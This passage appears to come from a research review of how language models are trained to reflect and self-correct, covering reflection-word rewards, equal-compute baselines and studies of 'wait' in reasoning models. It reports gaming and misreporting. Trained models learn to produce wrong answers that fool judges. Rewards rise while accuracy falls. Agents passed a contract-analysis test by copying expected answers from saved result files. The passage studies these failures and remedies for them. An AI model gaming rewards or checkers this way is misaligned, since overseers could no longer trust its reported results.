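Zhou found the same pattern on programming problems, without training. The model chose the program it judged best from a set of candidates. As the set grew from 1 to 16 programs, the gap between the model's judgments and the real test results grew from 20 points to 59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

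### Rewards for looking reflective

Some training methods reward signs of reflection, such as the word "wait", the length of the reasoning or the number of checks. These are easy to count, but a model can produce them without finding any mistakes.

Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, used such a reward to repair damage done by another one. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to write less, so they rewarded short answers. The model then almost stopped checking its work on easy problems. To counter this, they counted the words "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but", and divided by the length of the response to get a density D. The reward is

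min(0, D/D₀.₂ − 1),

where D₀.₂ is the density that 20% of the training responses fall below. A response with half that density loses 0.5. One with twice that density gets 0, the same as one exactly at the threshold, so the model gains nothing by repeating "wait" beyond that point.

The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests, with up to 16,000 tokens per answer. The last column is for GSM8K alone.

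| Training | Accuracy | Tokens used | Tokens per reflective word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 100% | 105 |
| Correctness reward | 81.2% | 102% | 98 |
| Correctness and length | 76.9% | 57% | 814 |
| Correctness, revised length and reflection | 82.1% | 72% | 142 |

The reflection reward seems to have worked as intended, but the last row also changes the length reward, which no longer favors short wrong answers, so comparing the two rows doesn't isolate the effect of counting words. More reflective wording also doesn't mean better answers. Averaged over the five tests, a version fine-tuned on shortened solutions used these words more often than the original model but was 0.9 points less accurate.

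In *GRPO and Reflection Reward for Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math models with a weighted sum of rewards for correctness, format and reflection. The reflection reward is based on four habits: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. The paper doesn't give a formula for scoring them. On 500 MATH problems, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 73.8%.

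The paper attributes 4.4 points of this gain to the reflection reward, because a model trained without it scored 69.4%. But the 69.4% comes from a separate project, Open R1, rather than a matching run by Wang, so other differences in training or testing could explain the gap of 22 problems. Wang also applied the same rewards to models that had first been fine-tuned on worked solutions, and their accuracy fell, from 66.2% to 57.6% for the 7B model and from 58.2% to 50.0% for the 1.5B. Wang attributes the drop to a mismatch between the two sets of training data. Either way, the reflection score rose throughout training, but we can infer little about accuracy from that, because any directly rewarded quantity should rise.

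Length is an even poorer sign of reflection, since GRPO can lengthen wrong answers without any reward for length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces this to standard GRPO dividing each answer's update by its number of tokens, which gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one. The paper proposes a version that removes this bias.

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) distinguishes effective reflections from text that merely uses reflection keywords, and rewards the effective ones. It reports better accuracy on two sets of competition problems, which suggests that the content of a reflection matters more than its presence.

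Training pressure on the text of reflections may also make that text a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

### Which remedies work?

A natural safeguard is to have a different judge check the result. Zhou tested this by showing the trained model's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in its training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
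|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

All the judges accepted more wrong answers after training, so the new errors were convincing in general, not just to one model. Training against the three-model panel made this worse. The panel went from accepting 41% of wrong answers to 73%, and a fourth judge, left out of the training, went from 56% to 85%. In the essay experiment, however, the same model exposed the inflated scores when it had no memory of the exchange. A fresh judge helps if the exchange has biased the old one, but not if the text itself is misleading.

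Zhou reduced false acceptances by making the judge write its own answer before using the one it had to assess. On 128 questions, the judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. However, this judge could solve 93% of the problems, so its own answers were almost as reliable as an answer key. On the programming problems, the same change cut an 8B judge's gap from 38 points to 23 but widened a 1.7B judge's gap from 59 to 64. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, which rules out essays. When used as a training reward, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer prevented the score inflation but did not make the model more accurate.

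Using even a few real answers in training can help prevent a model's score from rising without a matching gain in quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations improved at first, then its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Including known answers for just 1% of the training prompts prevented the collapse. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) first used real outcomes to train an agent to score its own work accurately, then continued training on those scores alone. This agent gained 2.8 points, while an agent without that preparation soon gave almost every attempt full marks and gained 0.5.

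Less evidence supports correctness gates, which reward good reflection only when the answer is also good. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends a gate when a model exploits a reward with several parts. *R²-Write* uses such a gate for writing. *See More, Think Deeper* (2026) rewards a video-understanding model's check whenever the final answer is right, whether the model kept a right draft or fixed a wrong one. This avoids the flaw of a progress bonus, which can reward a repaired mistake more than an answer that was right throughout, as *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) also notes.

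A gate is unreliable if agents can exploit its checker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that agents passed all 47 cases in a contract analysis test after finding saved result files and copying the expected answers. With the files and tools removed, the same system passed 68.1% of the cases.

A KL penalty may not be enough, because a harmful change can be small. Wahi notes that a model may already produce the exploit occasionally, so a small shift in probability is enough. Zhou's results support this. Choosing the best of 16 samples can't move the output distribution more than ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, from the original in KL divergence, yet the gap almost tripled. Zhou's DPO training had a similar constraint, with β set to 0.1, which was evidently too weak, though a larger value might have worked. Prompted revision, as in the essay experiment, involves no training, so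 a KL penalty can't be applied.

Human evaluation is still the most direct test of writing, especially where automatic judges disagree as much as they did about PIT. People can also check an automatic judge, but they need to test it on new material. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that developers adjusted until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, it matched them 51.9% of the time.

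The simplest remedy is to stop early. In the essay experiment, most of what the annotators valued came in the first round. Tao and colleagues ran up to five rounds on their maths task and found that repeated self-revision stopped helping almost immediately. Showing a model another model's answers sometimes produced a larger initial gain but no lasting progress, even though the two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions. These results favour a limit of one or two rounds over revising until the judge's score is high enough, because repeated revision inflates that score.

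## How much of the gain comes from reflection itself?

A model that scores higher after learning to reflect may have improved for reasons other than reflection. Training can make its first answers better, a second answer gives it another chance to be right, and a checker may have flagged which answers to change. Separating the effect of reflection from these other causes therefore takes several comparisons.

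The simplest baseline is the accuracy of the trained model's own first answers. Subtracting it from the final accuracy gives the gain from revision. Another copy of the model, trained only on single answers, is also a useful baseline, because learning to revise may limit how much the first answers improve.

Revision also takes compute that the system could use to generate independent answers. A fair baseline uses the same amount of compute to generate independent answers, then picks one by vote or with a reward model.

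Another control is a fresh retry, in which the model answers again without seeing its first answer or a reflection. This control matters most when the system retries only wrong answers. Suppose a model solves half of its questions 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so 60% of its first answers are right. If a checker sends back only the wrong ones, a fresh retry fixes 37.5% of them on average, and accuracy rises to 75% without any reflection. For the same reason, a test of unaided self-correction must not reveal to the model whether its first answer was right.

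The table marks which of these comparisons appear in the main results of seven methods.

| Method | Trained model's first answers | Equal number of independent answers | Retry without reflection | No answer key at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Yes, and a model trained on single answers | Yes | Only within a vote | Yes |
| ThinkTwice | Yes, and a model trained on single answers | No | No | Yes |
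| RISE | Yes | Yes | Only within a vote | Yes |
| Snell and colleagues' revision chains | Yes | Yes | Only with a reward model choosing | Yes |
| GLoRe | No, separate models draft and revise | Yes | Only with a reward model choosing | Yes |
| ReflectEvo | No, an untrained model writes them | No | Yes | In one test |
| Reflect, Retry, Reward | Yes | No | No | No |

Four of the seven papers compared revising answers with sampling an equal number of independent ones. Revision did better in SCoRe and GLoRe, and slightly better in Snell and colleagues' revision chains. In RISE, it did better only when a stronger teacher model had supplied the training examples. None of the four comparisons matched the number of tokens.

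### Revision and voting at equal cost

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven prompting methods with voting over independent answers that used the same number of tokens. Each method's critiques and reflections counted towards its total. The study used Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two maths tests, and no method saw the correct answers. To find a matching baseline for each method, Mirzaei drew 16 independent answers to each question and measured the accuracy and token count of voting over random subsets of them.

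No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method did reliably worse. The results below are for Self-Refine with three rounds of critique and revision.

| Model and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
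| 3B, MATH | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single answer. It lost to voting mainly because it used about five times as many tokens for no net gain, not because it changed right answers to wrong ones. A version of Reflexion that always reflected and retried did worse, with the 7B model's accuracy on MATH falling to 63.3%, 10 points below voting.

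When the 1.5B model decided for itself whether to use Reflexion's retry, it judged all its answers correct and never retried. Its scores still looked respectable for the compute used, because it answered each question only once.

These models had no training in reflection, so the results don't show that trained revision would also lose. They do show how much accounting for compute can change a comparison. *Refining Over Resampling* reaches the opposite conclusion about prompted revision, but it compares methods that start from eight answers, regardless of how much compute they use afterwards. Its own method puts each answer through four rounds of continuing, criticising and correcting, for a total of 104 model calls, compared with eight for a vote. The paper acknowledges that this is not an equal-budget comparison.

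Criticism also accounts for little of the method's largest gain. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% on MATH with a vote over eight answers and 58.0% with the full method. Without the criticism step, it still scored 55.6%. The extra calls may have helped mostly by letting the model finish or restate its solutions.

Revising the earlier attempt can still work better than starting again. In tests by Jiao and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 64.1% pass@4 when simply asked to revise, compared with 61.0% using Reflexion, which starts again after reflecting. They suggest that restarting discards useful partial work, which is plausible because their token limit cut some first answers short.

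### Reflection in models trained only on final answers

The methods in the table have the model write a second answer. Reasoning models instead write a long chain of thought before giving one answer, and they often check their work along the way. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the best-known report of this in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not been fine-tuned on instructions or worked reasoning, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response had the required format.

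On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and voting raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became more common. In the published example, the model is partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and restarts the derivation. The excerpt ends before the answer, so we can't tell whether restarting helped.

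Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can learn to reflect without anyone teaching it how. But GRPO rewards every part of a successful response, including any "wait" that didn't help, so we can't tell from the rise in accuracy how much the reflection contributed. The later and more widely used DeepSeek-R1 also trained on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, so it learned some of its reflective style by imitation.

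*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, and found that some responses already contained "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often. To test whether this helped, the researchers sampled 100 R1-Zero responses to each question that had prompted some reflection, and compared those with and without it. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty. Models reflect more on hard questions, which could otherwise make reflection look harmful.

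*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) reports something similar for models that reason about images. Reflective phrases were about twice as common in one GRPO-trained model as in the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the accuracy of the responses containing them fell from 20.2% to 18.7%. Such a small drop could occur because the two models used the phrases on different questions.

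In *Inherited, Not Invented* (October 2026), Kou, Hou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models that almost never used the word, accuracy on MATH rose by a median of 42.9 points. Yet in 17 of those runs, "wait" stayed below one use per 20,000 tokens, and other reflective openings, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not replace it. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on other models' reasoning started using it. Large gains from reinforcement learning evidently don't require reflective language, although a model can check its work without using such language.

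Kou and colleagues also found the best evidence that these words can be a response to actual errors. They gave OLMo-3 7B partly finished solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% after errors and from 19.9% to 25.4% after correct passages. The model became better at reacting to errors but also raised more false alarms. The test did not measure whether the model then corrected the errors.

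d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy partway through a response. They collected more than a million responses from small Qwen2.5 and Llama models during GRPO training, and had GPT-4o label the changes. Only 6.3% of responses contained one, and these were usually less accurate. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, 28.2% of them were right, compared with 66.1% of the others.

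Much of that kind of gap comes from differences between the questions. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap on MATH was 18.4 points overall but only 8.3 between responses to the same problem, after adjusting for sampling temperature. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model may change strategy when its first attempt is already failing.

They report the same pattern for DeepSeek-R1, but that test is hard to trust. R1 scored about 54% on MATH, whereas Guo and colleagues report 97.3%, so something in the set-up probably lowered its score. Labels from a language model also need care. Using human labels for 60 sentences from OLMo-3, Kou and colleagues estimated that the rate of revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over reinforcement learning. Labels from one model judge showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while those from a second agreed with the human labels.

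### What happens after the first candidate answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, keep thinking, and reach it again or change it before they finish. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection, so they didn't have to decide which words qualified. They then measured how often this reflection changed the result.

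The researchers collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five maths tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, OlympiadBench and MATH. The models ranged in size from 7 billion parameters to 685 billion (DeepSeek-R1-0528). Four, including gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small, were trained with reinforcement learning, and the other four were trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning.

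To find the candidates, another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each problem and its numbered lines of reasoning and listed every line that gave an answer or came within one trivial step of it. For instance, if a problem asked for the remainder after division by 1,000, a line ending in N = 123456 counted as the answer 456. A separate rule-based checker determined whether the answers were right. Human annotators reviewed 426 candidates from 100 responses and accepted 94%.

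More than 90% of the reflections repeated the previous candidate, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Average accuracy rose by only 1.5 to 3.5 points from the first candidate to the final answer, depending on the model. According to the paper's text, the reflections used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens.

The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it was. A response that states the right answer six times adds five confirmations to the count, and none of them had an error to fix. A better measure is how much reflection reduced the number of wrong answers. Averaging the paper's results over the eight models gives:

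| Test | First candidate right | Final answer right | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.2% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 88.4% | 89.0% | 5% |
| OlympiadBench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| MATH | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

On MATH, reflection removed about two fifths of the errors, but some of this reduction may come from how answers were extracted. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, the checker will usually mark it wrong, and the real answer that follows will look like a correction.

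### What training on reflections improves

Kang and colleagues then tested what models learn from reflective examples. They took correct solutions that stated the right answer more than six times, cut each one at a candidate answer, from the first to the sixth, and had the original model write a final answer from there. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each version. Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the least reflection covered 6,754 problems and the set with the most covered 3,405.

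Training on solutions with the most reflection rather than the least raised accuracy by about 4 points when the solutions came from Qwen3-8B, almost entirely through better first answers. With solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points. Reflection contributed 1.15 of those points, more than it did with Qwen3-8B but still less than better first answers did. Kang and colleagues suggest that longer examples expose the model to more ways of solving the same problem.

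Like Llama, Qwen2.5 did not get better at correcting mistakes when trained on more examples of successful correction. After a wrong candidate, its chance of getting the next one right was 4.1% when trained on no corrective examples and 3.6% when trained only on corrective examples. Kang and colleagues used the same roughly 6,000 problems in every training set and varied only the solutions, so differences between problems can't explain the result.

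Reinforcement learning gave a similar result in two open models, MiroMind-M1-RL 7B and 32B. It improved first answers by 7.7 points in the 7B model and 4.6 in the 32B model, but increased the gain from reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Both models could already reflect before this training, so these figures measure what the training added, not the full benefit of reflection.

### Stopping early

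If most reflection only confirms an answer, a system could save tokens by stopping sooner. Kang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to spot candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them. Stopping at the first candidate saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%.

A second small model then predicted from the question alone whether reflection was likely to help. If so, the system waited for a third candidate. This saved 24.5% of the tokens, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points to 81.8%, which means about 19% more wrong answers. A more cautious setting saved 12% of the tokens and lost 1 point. Reflection after the first answer therefore improves accuracy, but it uses many tokens for the improvement it brings.

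### Checks before the first answer

The main objection to Kang and colleagues' conclusion is that their definition of reflection excludes corrections made before the first candidate answer. If a model notices a sign error on line 20 and fixes it before reaching any answer, they count the fix as part of the first try. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote about 12,300 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,700 after it, so most of its opportunities to check its work came in the part they did not examine.

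Kou and colleagues' test with inserted errors supports this objection, because the model often reacted to a mistake in the middle of a solution. But they also cite earlier work in which suppressing words such as "wait" only slightly reduced the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning. Neither result shows how many errors models fix before giving an answer. Researchers could measure this by inserting errors and following each solution to its end.

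### Hard problems

Rare corrections could still be valuable if they happen on problems that the model seldom solves. Results on the five tests give mixed support for this. Reflection helped least on AIME 2024 and only a little on AIME 2025, two of the hardest tests, but it added the most points on OlympiadBench. The models also reflected less on hard problems. Magistral Small gave an average of 9.3 candidate answers per response on MATH but only 3.9 on AIME 2024.

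Correction may be more useful if the system chooses when to ask for it. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B to reconsider its answers to MATH questions and answer again. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and the gain was larger on questions where the model had been most uncertain. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

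Answering every question again from scratch would, on average, have left accuracy unchanged, so the gain came from more than resampling. But every prompt asked the model to reconsider, so we can't tell whether that request helped or whether any second round of reasoning would have raised accuracy as much.

Long proofs may offer more room for correction than problems with a single numerical answer. DeepSeekMath-V2's scores on olympiad proofs rose with more revision attempts, though those scores came from its own verifier.

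### Newer and larger models

Most of the published evidence comes from small or older models. SCoRe used Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, and most of the other trained methods used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Mirzaei's largest model has 7 billion. Kou and colleagues studied reinforcement learning runs on models with up to 32 billion, and they say that training at the scale of the leading models remains untested. They also found "wait" in newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B, but its presence doesn't show how often those models correct an error.

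It is hard to predict how the results would change with model size. Mirzaei had each model choose the best of eight answers and compared that choice with a vote over the same eight. On GSM8K, the model's choice was 8.0 points less accurate than the vote at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 points less accurate at 7 billion, where the difference could have been due to chance. Self-Refine did not similarly narrow its gap with voting. Larger models may therefore become better at judging answers without benefiting much more from rewriting them.

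Jiao and colleagues report that prompting a leading model to reflect slightly lowered its score on AIME 2024, but they tested prompting, not the checking a model learns in training. DeepSeek-R1-0528, by far the largest model in Kang and colleagues' study, gained 1.5 points from reflection, the least of any model they tested. It also had the fewest errors left to fix, and reflection removed about 14% of them. Kang and colleagues' method requires the full text of a model's reasoning, so outside researchers can't repeat the test on models whose developers keep that text private.
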